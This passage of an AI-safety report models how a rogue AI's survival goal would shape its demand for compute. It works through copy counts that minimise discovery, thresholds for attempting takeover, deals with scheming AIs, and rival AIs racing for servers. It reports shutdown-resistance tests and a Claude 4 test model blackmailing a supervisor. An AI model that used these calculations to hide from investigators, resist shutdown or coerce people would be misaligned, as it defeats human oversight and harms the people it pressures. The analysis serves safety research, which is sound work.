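He tested quantilizers in three simple game environments, each of which gave the agent a misleading score. In a pinball game, for instance, a player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers for ever, which the designer didn't want. Agents that maximised the score exploited it in all three games, and the quantilizers did better than those agents. A quantilizer that learned from the top 1% of human attempts was also clearly better than plain imitation in a game about a hopping robot, but in the other two games the quantilizers did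 somewhat worse than imitation. *Quantilization*, an entry in the online forum LessWrong's wiki, calls the idea more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could practically build.

A quantilizer's main weakness is that somebody has to specify which actions are ordinary. Turner and Tadepalli prove that a quantilizer which treats all outcomes as equally ordinary has the same tendency towards larger sets of outcomes as a maximiser, so all of the restraint has to come from the list of actions and their weights. If the list came from the records of careful system administrators, an AI that escaped and still chose in this way would probably rent a few servers and pay for them. If it came from records of criminals who hijack household devices, taking over a million machines might be fairly ordinary, and the top 10% would contain the most successful cases.

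## What a goal of survival asks for

An AI's survival is harder to define than having 32 paperclips, because people can copy a program, pause it for a year, restart it in another country, or retrain it until it behaves quite differently. So far in this report, survival has meant that the AI tries to keep at least one copy of itself running. Other goals could also count as survival. Some would take far less compute, and some could take far more.

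A survival goal has to specify what must last, how the agent weighs its chances, and how far ahead it looks.

### What has to last

An AI might want any of these to continue:

- its stored weights, so that a file containing them exists somewhere
- one running process, so that this particular run never stops
- its values, so that some capable system goes on pursuing what the AI now pursues
- at least one running copy
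- every running copy

Two cases help tell these goals apart. In one, a copy sits on a disk and nobody ever runs it. In the other, a successor is running but has different values.

| What has to last | A stored copy that nobody runs | A running successor with altered values |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | Success | Failure, unless the old file still exists |
| One running process | Failure | Success, if the process never stopped |
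| The values | Failure, because nothing acts on them | Failure |
| At least one running copy | Failure | Depends on how much a copy may change |
| Every running copy | Failure | Depends on how much a copy may change |

The last two goals sound alike but lead to opposite behaviour. Suppose each copy has a 20% chance of failing within the year. With two copies, the chance that at least one lasts is 96%, but the chance that both last is 64%. An AI that wanted every copy to last would therefore do best not to make a second one. An AI that cared about one running process would have no use for copies either, though it might want guards and a spare power supply for its machine.

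An AI whose goal is for at least one copy of itself to survive can lose some copies and still meet that goal. Omohundro nevertheless expects each copy to keep protecting itself, because it will be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the other copies' commitment.

Copies of an AI can also diverge. *Eigenism* (2026), which treats an AI's identity as a matter of degree, suggests that an instance with enough history of its own becomes something distinct, unless someone merges or prunes the instances early. *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026) imagines an AI person, Shriya, who backs herself up once a year. If the restored version differed hugely from her, the paper would say it merely resembled her, but there is no sharp line between resembling Shriya and being her. A rogue AI whose spare copy had spent a year on its own in another country would have to decide whether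 the copy still counted as the same AI.

What counts as survival can be unclear even within a single run. A model's persona, the character it displays, sometimes changes suddenly mid-conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) compares the view that this change produces a new individual with the view that the same instance continues. An AI that held the second view could believe it had survived even after its values had changed completely.

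### A disk in a vault

Storing a model costs very little compared with running it. A single drive, priced at $100 for illustration, could hold the trillion-parameter model's 500 GB of weights, while running the model costs $480 a day. An AI whose only goal was to keep its weights in existence could store copies on a few drives in different places and use no inference compute, as long as somebody replaced any drive that failed.

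A company may do this without prompting from the AI. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every model the company has released publicly, or used heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It calls this a small, low-cost step. Anthropic can't afford to keep every old model available to users, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models. A model whose only goal was to preserve its weights would have little reason to escape from Anthropic, unless it expected to outlast the company.

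But an AI might not regard a stored file as survival. *Model weight preservation*, an essay from a newsletter on digital minds, compares weights to DNA. If scientists used your stored DNA to produce people with exactly your genes, you wouldn't expect to wake up as one of them. The essay concedes that weights encode a model's psychology, whereas DNA doesn't encode a person's. But it argues that even an exact psychological double of you in a distant galaxy wouldn't keep you alive. A promise to store its weights wouldn't reassure an AI that accepted this reasoning.

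*Claude's Right to Die?* (Goldstein and Lederman, 2025) comes closer to making survival depend on running. Goldstein and Lederman distinguish a model from its instances, each of which begins when a user opens a conversation. They think that if anything here has a mind, it is the instance, because separate instances don't share information, can compete with one another, and can behave very differently. Pausing a conversation is like dreamless sleep if somebody later resumes it, but if nobody does, the instance's life ended when the conversation was paused.

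On that view, whether a stored copy has survived depends on what happens to it later. An AI that thought a stored copy had a 5% chance of being run again would value it a twentieth as much as a copy that was certain to run, so it would accept considerable risks to keep running on a server. Consistent with this, *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that models in Palisade Research's shutdown tests resisted more when the researchers told them they would never run again. But that wording may simply have prompted the models to act out a familiar story.

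### A successor that wants something else

In tests with fictional scenarios, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that didn't share its values. When the company interviewed Claude Sonnet 3.6 before retiring it, the model was generally neutral about its retirement. An AI that cares about its values has a reason to object to some successors and welcome others, which also affects whether it would want to improve itself.

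*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the usual view that AIs able to improve themselves "probably will", since being smarter helps with almost anything. The law professor Peter Salib disagrees in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), arguing that a more capable AI threatens the AI that creates it for the same reasons it threatens people.

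He imagines an AI that makes paperclips and wants a more capable successor. If it tells the successor to collect steel, the successor may dismantle the hardware its creator runs on. If it gives the successor the same goal, the result depends on how that goal is worded. If the goal credits each AI only for the paperclips it makes itself, the first AI has built a competitor that is better at getting steel.

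The two AIs could instead share a single scoring function. Salib thinks this would still fail, because an AI that was scored on making paperclips and made them by bending metal may have come to value bending metal, much as the agent in the earlier example came to value keys. A cleverer AI trained on the same score might discover that casting paperclips is quicker and come to value casting. It would make more paperclips, but it wouldn't share its creator's goal of bending metal. The creator also couldn't easily copy its real goals into the new AI, because they are spread over billions of parameters in a form that nobody can yet read.

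Salib says that his point is about preserving goals, and that he can ignore puzzles about whether the improved version would still be the same AI. The danger to the AI's goals is therefore the same whether it builds a separate successor or rewrites its own code. Posting on the AI Alignment Forum as petersalib, he adds that the altered AI would not want to change back, because by then it would be protecting its new goals.

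Salib also thinks that AIs will recognise the danger in time. Most people can understand why a more capable AI might be dangerous, only a few can build one, and nobody knows how to guarantee its goals. If AI systems acquire these abilities in the same order, they will see the risk before they can improve themselves, and will then wait until they know how to guarantee a more capable AI's goals. He predicts that AI will plateau at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs have any say. People still decide when to train the next model, so rapid progress since 2024 doesn't test his prediction.

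How much an AI should worry that a successor will have different values depends on how long it wants its own values to last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has a 96.25% chance of surviving each year as it is. A successor would have a 99% chance each year, but there is a 20% chance that it would have different values, which the AI counts as failure. Over one year, upgrading to the successor gives a 79% chance of success, so the AI should stay as it is. Over 20 years, upgrading gives 65% and staying the same gives 47%. Upgrading becomes the better choice at eight years. But if the AI expected to learn within five years how to make a successor keep its values, waiting until then to upgrade would give it a 71% chance over the same 20 years.

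One way Salib considers for an AI to get stronger without new training is to make exact copies of itself, which would have the same goals. But if the AI's goal refers to the AI itself, as in "maximise the metal that I bend", each copy is a competitor. He expects such goals to be the default, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. For survival, this means that a copy that keeps running in the AI's place helps if the AI wants "some copy of this model" to keep running, but not if it wants "me" to keep running.

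The other way is faster hardware, which Salib considers relatively safe for the AI's goals, though running much faster might give it new priorities. People would be more likely to notice the new hardware, especially if the AI had to build a chip factory. If Salib is right, an AI that cares about its values has less use for training compute but may want more inference compute, because running more or faster copies of the same model is less likely to change its goals.

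### Enough, most or longest

Even when it is clear what has to last, the agent's goal can take different forms. Suppose a woman with a serious illness has to choose between three treatments, and her daughter is getting married in June. The first treatment gives her a 92% chance of being at the wedding, and the second gives her 95%. The third gives her only 60%, but would probably cure her if it worked. If she would be content with a 90% chance of being there, either of the first two will do. If she wants the best chance, she should take the second. If she wants the longest life expectancy, she should probably take the third.

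An AI could aim to reach a set probability of surviving to a given date, to maximise its probability of surviving to that date, or to maximise its expected lifespan. The first goal would make it a satisficer, and either of the others would make it a maximiser. If it maximises probability, its utility is bounded because a probability can't exceed 1. If it maximises lifespan, its utility is unbounded unless it discounts the distant future.

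### Three copies or a hundred

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much these goals differ. An AI can keep any number of running copies, N. Each has a 20% chance of failing within a year, independently of the others. Each copy also adds a 1% chance that investigators find the whole set and shut it down. The AI lasts the year if at least one copy keeps working and nobody finds the set, so

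chance of survival = (1 − 0.2^N) × 0.99^N

| Copies | Chance that at least one survives | Expected number of surviving copies | Chance that every copy survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.2% | 0.8 | 79.2% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 1.6 | 62.7% |
| 3 | 96.3% | 2.3 | 49.7% |
| 4 | 95.9% | 3.1 | 39.3% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 7.2 | 9.7% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 29.3 | almost 0 |

An AI that is content with a 90% chance of survival, and adds copies one at a time until it reaches that level, stops at two. Any number from two to ten would satisfy it, so it could end up with as many as ten if its method of choosing didn't favour small numbers. An AI that maximises its chance of survival stops at three, because a fourth copy would add more risk through discovery than it would remove by serving as a backup. An accumulator that maximises the expected number of surviving copies makes about a hundred and accepts a 37% chance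 that any survive.

The gap widens as hiding gets easier. If each copy adds a 0.1% chance of discovery instead of 1%, the survival maximiser goes from three copies to five, while the accumulator goes from about a hundred to about a thousand. At 0.01%, the numbers are six and about ten thousand. The survival maximiser adds so few because each extra copy cuts the remaining risk of failure by a factor of five, so there is soon little risk left to remove.

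### If nobody is looking

With no risk of discovery, the chance of survival is 1 − 0.2^N. This rises with N but never reaches 1, so the survival maximiser has no stopping point, as in the earlier example with free servers.

In *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) help to show that this doubt soon becomes very small. They ask whether something that can copy itself could last for ever. If it keeps a fixed number of copies and replaces each one that fails, it will still lose them all eventually, because in some year they will all fail together. With three copies and the 20% failure rate above, it has a 45% chance of lasting a century and zero chance of lasting for ever.

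But even very slow growth in the number of copies can change this. Sandberg and Armstrong prove that logarithmic growth is enough, provided that it isn't too slow. With a 20% failure rate, the AI must add a copy at least every time its age multiplies by some fixed number smaller than five. If it starts with three copies and adds one each time its age doubles, it has a nearly 99% chance of lasting for ever, and after a million years it has 22 copies. A strict maximiser would still want more, but all the compute in the world could raise its chance by little more than one percentage point, so almost any drawback to getting more would be enough to stop it.

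An AI that becomes harder to find over time might not have to grow at all. Suppose it keeps one copy, and the risk of losing that copy is 20% in the first year, a quarter of that in the second, a ninth of it in the third, and so on. The copy then has a 70% chance of lasting for ever. If the risk falls more slowly, to half its first-year level in the second year and a third of it in the third, the AI will eventually lose a single copy, but if it keeps two and replaces them as needed, it has about a 94% chance of lasting for ever. So the AI may need very little compute to survive if investigators lose interest in it.

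These results mostly assume that the copies fail independently. In practice, Sandberg and Armstrong expect the main danger to come from events that destroy all the copies together. They also consider backups that become more tempting targets as their number grows. If the shared risk still falls towards zero as the AI adds copies, fairly slow growth is usually still enough. If the shared risk never falls towards zero, the AI can't survive for ever, however many copies it adds. This is true of the AI in the copies model, which faces a risk of nearly 4% even in its safest year.

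### Twenty years ahead

A risk of 4% is small for one year but adds up. If the survival maximiser restores its three copies at the start of each year, its chance of lasting 20 years is 0.9625^20, or about 47%. Adding copies wouldn't help, because three is already the best number for each year.

Now suppose that the AI can instead attempt a takeover, which has a 50% chance of making it permanently safe and otherwise destroys it. If it only wants to be running in a year's time, it should refuse, because it would be giving up a 96% chance for a 50% one. From about 19 years on, it should accept. With other odds the switch comes earlier or later:

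| Chance that the takeover works | Horizon from which it beats hiding |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3 years |
| 50% | 19 years |
| 10% | 61 years |
| 1% | 121 years |

The accumulator would gamble on a takeover much sooner than the survivor. By the end of a year in hiding, it can expect to have about 29 working copies. If a successful takeover would give it a million copies, it should accept any chance of success better than about one in 34,000, even if it looks only one year ahead. With the same horizon, the survivor would need a chance above 96%. So the two goals lead to very different behaviour over short periods when expansion is dangerous, but similar behaviour over long periods when a takeover is possible.

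The exact form of the survival goal matters even more here than in the choice between two copies and three. An AI that each January wants only a 90% chance of lasting until December can keep two copies indefinitely. It will probably be gone within 20 years, but its goal never extends that far. An AI that wants a 90% chance of lasting the whole 20 years can't get it by hiding, since even three copies give it that chance for only two years. It would accept any takeover plan that was at least 90% likely to work. If it had no such plan, none of its options would meet its standard, so it couldn't use the standard to choose between them.

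A duration maximiser can expect to last about 26 years in hiding. A one-in-10,000 chance of lasting a million years is worth 100 years in expectation, so the AI would take that gamble and almost certainly lose. If it instead valued each year 5% less than the one before, it would refuse the takeover at even odds and require a 56% chance of success. In the most extreme case, an AI that cares only about lasting for ever should prefer any gamble that offers some chance of permanent safety, however small, because in this model its chance of lasting for ever in hiding is zero.

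A survivor that plans a takeover still has no reason to run a hundred copies first. Suppose it could attempt the takeover now with a 50% chance of success, or spend a year getting stronger. If it prepares with three copies, waiting is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success above 52%. With ten copies, the threshold is 55%. With a hundred copies, waiting is never worthwhile, even if the takeover would then be certain to work, because the AI has only a 37% chance of surviving the year. Until it acts, a survivor with a very long horizon might therefore look just like one that wants to last until next year.

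### What the copies model leaves out

The AI in the model pays no rent and has no other use for its copies, so they can't earn money or help one another hide. It might want more than three copies if extra compute let it notice investigators sooner. It would also want more if investigators usually missed some of them, but the effect of missed copies may be small. If discovery wiped out the whole set only half the time, the survival maximiser would go from three copies to four. The model also keeps every risk the same from year to year, although both the AI and the people looking for it would probably learn.

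An AI with a goal of survival has more options than hiding and takeover. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that people's power to switch an AI off or change its goal makes the AI less likely to achieve almost any goal that it regards as settled. Clark doesn't conclude that the AI will try to remove those people. It might instead comply, make itself indispensable or influence the people in charge, depending on the disadvantages of each option. An AI that people wanted to keep running might survive longer than one with three secret copies, and it would need no spare servers of its own.

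The model also unrealistically lets the AI attempt a takeover on the first day. A small AI on rented servers would first have to become much stronger. *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, an online essay, argues that an escaped AI would therefore have to hide, improve itself and accumulate resources, and that these tasks interfere with one another. Large training runs would make the AI easier to find, but without them it would have no advantage over other AIs. Gathering money and computers would take time away from self-improvement and also make the AI more visible. The essay compares a rogue AI to a start-up that must also hide its owners and aims.

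A survivor with a short horizon avoids most of this conflict because it can hide and do little else. The accumulator has to hide and gather resources at the same time. A survivor that plans far enough ahead to want a takeover faces all three tasks, and if Salib is right, self-improvement also puts its values at risk.

The essay says that the AI could alternate between periods of hiding, improving and accumulating, but that this would take longer than working with unlimited compute. In the copies model, alternating is also more dangerous. An AI that needs a year with ten copies to build up its strength has a 90% chance of surviving if it does so without a break. If it spreads that year's work over three years and runs only three copies the rest of the time, its chance falls to 84%, because it faces the same risk while growing and more risk while waiting. Pauses would help only if they made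 investigators lose track of it.

A reader objected that secret training runs aren't difficult, since almost nobody knows what AI companies such as SSI and Thinking Machines are training. The essay's author accepted the point but replied that whoever supplies their data centres presumably knows who the customer is. A company can keep its research secret while signing contracts in its own name. A rogue AI would also have to hide its identity from its supplier, or find a person or company willing to sign for it.

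The essay suggests that a different kind of AI could avoid the problem by pretending to be aligned and allying itself with the owner of a large AI company, who wants power as much as it does. It could then train and expand in the company's own data centres without having to hide from the people who run them.

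## Other agents: bargains, rivals and selection among copies

An AI that allied itself with the owner of an AI company would get its compute by agreement. Developers could also openly offer compute to an AI, which would cost them very little if the AI had modest wants. At the illustrative rent of $60 a day for one chip, a model with 26 billion parameters could run for about $22,000 a year.

### The price of a modest AI

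Suppose that developers offer to keep one copy of the survivor running. If they are honest, the copy has a 99% chance of lasting each year. If they are lying, they delete it at once. The survivor should accept if its confidence that they are honest is higher than

chance of surviving in hiding ÷ chance of surviving under an honest offer

In the copies model, the survivor has a 96% chance of lasting a year in hiding. If it looks only one year ahead, it should accept the developers' offer only if it is at least 97% sure the offer is honest. Over 20 years, its chance of surviving is 47% in hiding and 82% under an honest offer, so being 57% sure is enough. An AI with only a 10% chance of evading investigators for a year would need hardly any trust in the developers to accept.

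*Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is about AIs that secretly work against their developers while appearing to cooperate. It suggests that developers can make up for weak credibility by offering more. This would work on the accumulator, which expects to have about 29 working copies after a year in hiding. It should accept an offer of 30 copies if it fully trusts the offer, or an offer of 60 if it thinks there is an even chance that the offer is honest. The survivor wants only one running copy, so it needs little to be satisfied, but offering it ten would do almost nothing to make up for its doubts about the offer.

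The accumulator's price also rises steeply if it has any chance of taking over. A 1% chance of a million copies is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 10,000 copies, which would cost $219 million a year at one chip each. One commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* says that buying off AIs with bounded utility is "super cheap" by comparison, as a share of all future resources.

Redwood Research nevertheless thinks that some AIs with unlimited wants would make a deal. An early schemer may have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control, and it can expect a more capable successor with different goals to replace it. If its chance of controlling everything is one in a thousand, it should prefer a promise it trusts of 1% of everything. In return, it could reveal its own sabotage or help developers guard against later AIs.

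It is hard to find anyone who can promise 1% of everything. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that future humanity doesn't exist yet, so it can't sign a contract, and that people alive today have no authority to commit its resources. A commenter doubts that technology companies have the authority to negotiate at all, and expects governments to strongly disapprove of anyone who bargains with an AI known to be misaligned.

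### Meeting the wants that cost little

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes a less formal arrangement, in which developers give an AI nearly everything it wants that is easy to provide, such as a high score for its work, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. If they satisfy 99% of its wants and it is 80% confident that they will continue, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 0.99 × 0.8, or about 79%. If they gave it nothing, it might attempt one with a much lower chance of success.

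Developers would work out how much to offer the AI by repeatedly giving it a choice between a sure reward and a gamble, and honouring whatever it chose. This doesn't work for a wish to have its weights stored permanently, because in the end the developers will either store them or not, so they would have to rely on asking the AI. They also can't bargain with something the AI already has. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its released models in any case, so a model that wanted only that would have nothing left to bargain for.

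*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises a more basic objection. People soon have enough oxygen, but many would keep improving the world for as long as they saw easy ways to do it. A set of wants can't be fully satisfied if one of them has no limit, so an AI with a hundred modest wants and one unlimited one would still have a use for more compute.

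This is correct, but the AI would also have something to lose. Suppose satisfying its modest wants is worth 90 to it, a takeover would add 10 by serving its unlimited want, and a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. If developers already satisfy the modest wants, a takeover is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 90%. If they don't, any chance of success is enough. But if a takeover would add 10,000, a chance of about 1% is enough even when the modest wants are satisfied. So developers need to know how strong the unlimited want is, and an AI has good reason to hide that from them.

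Redwood Research sees another danger in such a mixture. If 90% of an AI's unintended motivation takes few resources to satisfy and 10% is ambitious, satisfying the 90% leaves the ambitious part to determine what the AI does next. The satisfied part still restrains the AI somewhat, because it gives the AI a reason to avoid getting caught.

### Promises in both directions

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that a legal right not to be shut down would fail on its own, even with an AI that wants to survive, because the AI wouldn't trust people to honor it. The right would burden people and bring them nothing new, so they would be tempted to withdraw it. If AIs were growing stronger, people would also have a reason to strike while they still could. International relations scholars call this the Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed a war on Sparta's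 fear of a rising Athens.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. They start from a game in which people and AIs can each attack or ignore the other. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would prefer peace.

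Contracts also let the two sides trade repeatedly. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for compute that it can use as it likes. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, each will have gained more than 5,000 after 1,667 exchanges, more than either could have gained from a surprise attack.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges are needed. But with a large enough discount, no number of exchanges is enough. If each is worth 0.1% less than the one before, their total value can never exceed 3,000, so a surprise attack still yields more. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon is in roughly this position. Contracts make peace possible, but each side still has to believe that the other will choose it, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack (1,000) than to trade (nothing).

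Contracts would also change how an AI gets compute more than how much it wants. The survivor could stop trading once its upkeep was secure, while the accumulator would keep buying for as long as anyone would sell. The accumulator might end up with more compute than it could have kept hidden, though people would know about it and would have received something in exchange.

AIs can't currently own property, so someone else would have to hold their payments. Redwood Research suggests a foundation with trustees who represent the AI's interests. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favors quick, irreversible payments that the AI can verify, such as money it spends immediately. But such payments would be little use to the survivor, because nobody can hand over next year's running time today, and whoever controls the power supply can break a promise to provide it in any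 month.

An AI also has reason to doubt that an offer is real, because developers often test models in invented situations. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* compares the effect to the boy who cried wolf. It reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, offered an older model, Claude 3 Opus, a chance to object to tasks it disliked, along with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. The model accepted more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. But the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to pass its objections to Fish. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that models respond to being heard than that they respond to payment.

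The AI's own promises are no easier to check. Transformer points out that it isn't clear whether a promise made in one conversation binds the same model in another. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* mentions a sanctuary where escaped AIs could retire on an allowance instead of attempting a takeover. An escaped AI might accept the allowance and still keep a secret copy elsewhere in case the sanctuary closed, and its hosts could count only the copies inside the sanctuary.

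### When safety depends on what rivals have

In the copies model, the survivor has its best chance with three copies, regardless of what other AIs do. If it has rivals, the best number may depend on their choices. Suppose two survivors compete for the same poorly protected servers. Each starts with three and can double its holding as often as it likes. If they hold equal numbers, each has a 90% chance of lasting the year. If one holds more, its chance is 97% and the other's is 70%. But every three servers beyond the first three reduce an AI's chance by 4 percentage points, because investigators can find it more easily.

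If one AI goes from three servers to six, its chance rises to 93% and its rival's falls to 70%. The rival then does best to match it, which leaves both at 86%. Both are worse off than when they started, but if only one went back to three servers, its chance would fall to 70%.

If each AI could see how many servers the other held, the race would stop at six, because going to 12 would give an AI only an 85% chance. But AIs in hiding can't easily count each other's servers. If one thinks there is more than about an 8% chance that its rival has gone to 12, it should go to 12 as well. When both do, their chances fall to 78%. The race stops there because an AI facing a rival with 24 servers would do better to drop back to three and accept being behind.

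Neither AI wants more servers for their own sake, and each would agree to stay at three if it could trust the other. Salib and Goldstein cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that rational actors prefer to attack when attacking has the advantage and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Preparations involving servers are hard to tell apart in this way, because a spare copy and a copy preparing an attack can run on identical machines.

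Human defenders have a different effect, because they can look for the compute itself. If better monitoring raised the risk of discovery in the copies model from 1% to 5% per copy, the survivor's best number of copies would fall from three to two. Stronger defenders raise its demand only where extra compute helps it in ways they can't easily see, for example by letting it move before a quicker provider closes its account. The arms-race argument is therefore more convincing for rival AIs than for human defenders.

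Rivals can also bargain. One reader of *Satisficers want to become maximisers* thought that an AI gaining power might grant a weaker AI's modest requests to keep it from becoming an opponent. The weaker AI would then not need as many servers as its rival, but it would depend on the rival's promise just as it would have depended on a promise from its developers.

### The copies that spread

Even if most escaped AIs wanted only a few copies of themselves, most of the copies running a year later might come from the AIs that kept multiplying. Suppose that two AIs escape. One stops at three running copies. The other starts with one copy and doubles every month, reaching 1,024 after ten months. By then, 99.7% of the running copies descend from the second AI, although half of the escaped AIs stopped at three copies and none has changed its goal.

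Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, based the argument of his 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* on the usual conditions for evolution: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others. He was mainly concerned with companies and armed forces competing by handing more and more work to AIs. But the same conditions could hold for AIs that nobody employs.

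In 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published a more concrete scenario, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. Rogue AIs earn money, spend it on compute, copy themselves onto it and evade shutdown until they form a large population. METR found no decisive barrier to this for sufficiently capable AIs. It estimated that AIs that captured 5% of the market for one kind of email fraud would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and thought they could hide in many small clusters of computers.

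The expanding line can keep growing only if it can get more compute. At one $60-a-day chip per copy, its 1,024 copies would cost about $22 million a year. An annual income of $200 million could support about 9,000 copies, so the doubling would have to stop early in the fourteenth month unless the AIs found more money or stole compute. Even if it stopped there, the expanding line would outnumber the modest one by about 3,000 to one.

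Selection also needs variation in goals, but copies of a model have identical weights. If the original is content with three copies, so is each exact duplicate. Differences could come from separate memories or instructions, further training, or people who modify openly available weights. Different models might also escape with different goals from the start. An AI that guards its goals would try to prevent such changes in its own line, but a single failure could be enough for a faster-copying variant to outnumber the rest. If one of 1,000 copies began doubling every month and the number of others stayed constant, its descendants would be in the majority after ten months.

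Defenders can reverse the result if finding one copy leads them to the rest. If each copy has a 1% chance each month of leading investigators to its entire line, the modest line has a 74% chance of lasting ten months. The expanding line has a chance of about one in 29,000, because it exposes many more copies. But if investigators remove only the copies they find, and find 1% each month, the expanding line still reaches about 926 copies after ten months. To stop the growth, they would have to remove at least half of the copies every month.

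So removal favours AIs that are hard to notice, which may be those that stay small or those that spread without leaving links between copies. Redwood Research describes a similar effect in training, based on a scenario by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Developers penalise an AI when they catch it misbehaving, and it learns to misbehave only where they won't notice. Training changes one model, while removal changes which copies are left, but in both cases a lack of visible trouble is weak evidence that an AI is modest.

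Selection would also complicate the sanctuary for escaped AIs. An allowance for each copy that arrived would reward the lineages that copied themselves most, so the sanctuary would have to give each lineage a fixed amount and find a way to tell which copies were related. Even then, the AIs with modest wants would be the most likely to accept, and those still in hiding would increasingly be the ones that wanted more than the sanctuary could provide.

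## What AI systems have done so far

Competing lines of escaped AIs are still hypothetical. The evidence so far comes from laboratory tests and from accidents during training and testing, nearly all in 2025 and 2026. For each case, we can ask whether the system acted to keep running, whether it gained compute or access to other people's computers, and whether it kept acquiring more once its task or survival was secure. Only the last would distinguish an accumulator from a survivor. We also have to consider other explanations for the behaviour, because several of these cases look quite different on a second reading.

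### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The best-known evidence on self-preservation comes from Palisade Research, which asked 13 models to work through a list of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, each model received a warning that its next request would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

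Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. When Palisade told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the instruction added that they should shut down even if this interfered with their task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate fell to 2% only when Palisade gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

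Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a similar experiment, mainly on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers changed only what they told the model or when the shutdown came, and ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown interrupts the maths problems | 7% |
| The same, with advance notice that the model must allow a shutdown | 84% |
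| The same, with a clear statement that shutdown takes priority over the problems | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it and its own copy will be wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7% isn't comparable with Palisade's figures, because DeepMind counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only looked at a few files first. The last three rows are more informative. Gemini had no failures in 1,000 runs, so its true rate of resistance under those conditions is very probably below 0.3%. The researchers also ran the same versions 500 times each on o3 and o4-mini, and neither model tried to avoid shutdown.

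Gemini's written reasoning fits this pattern. In runs where it had advance notice and still failed to comply, the reasoning cited a need to finish the problems or at least avoid losing its work. In 89% of those runs, the reasoning also showed suspicion of a trick, with doubts about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

Models in Palisade's tests reportedly resisted shutdown more when they were told they would never run again. In Google DeepMind's tests, an equivalent warning made no difference once the instructions made clear which one took priority. Both results could be right if a threat to the model affects its behavior only when its instructions are ambiguous. But Palisade's clarified instructions were less effective than DeepMind's at preventing resistance, even when DeepMind tried them in its own version of the test. Results that depend so heavily on wording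 are weak evidence about a model's preferences, and DeepMind accepts that they don't rule out a mild preference for survival.

Thorstad points out that Palisade studied one task with no serious harm at stake, and that one of the 13 models accounted for most of the resistance despite a clear instruction. That is a good reason not to infer that AI models commonly wish to survive. However, the three most capable models resisted most when they had no such instruction, which is less reassuring.

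### Finishing the job or staying alive

A surgeon who ignores a fire drill halfway through an operation wants to finish the operation, and will leave once the patient is safe. A squatter in the same building won't leave at any time. If you visited only during the operation, you would see both refuse to leave and might conclude that they wanted the same thing.

A commenter on DeepMind's post and one of the investigators disagreed about how much this difference matters. The commenter argued that instrumental convergence predicts that models will try to stay on to finish a task, and that these models complied only because, for now, they care more about following explicit instructions. Developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut, and the commenter expects this instrumental reasoning to become more influential as they train models on longer tasks. The investigator distinguished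 a narrow motive, avoiding shutdown because it would interrupt the current task, from a general tendency toward self-preservation instilled by training, and thought that the narrow motive and instruction-following were enough to explain everything in the experiment. The commenter replied that no separate tendency was needed, because a model would only have to think harder and notice that staying on helps with many tasks.

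In theory, an AI may try to preserve itself only so that it can finish a task. Omohundro's hypothetical chess robot, for example, resists being unplugged because it wants to win at chess. This motive lasts only as long as the task, so it leads to a very different demand for compute than a desire to survive for its own sake. Suppose a server has a 10% chance of failing in a year. Over a ten-minute set of maths problems, the risk is about two in a million, so a spare server is practically useless. Over a five-year job, the risk is 41%, and the AI has good reason to keep a backup. On a long enough job, it would start to behave like an AI that wants to survive for its own sake.

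DeepMind's final version of the test distinguishes self-preservation from an attempt to finish the task. The task was already over, so resisting shutdown would only have kept the model running, and the model complied every time.

### A threat and a thousand recommendations

Thorstad describes an Anthropic test of self-preservation in which a Claude 4 model had access to fictional emails. From these, the model could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

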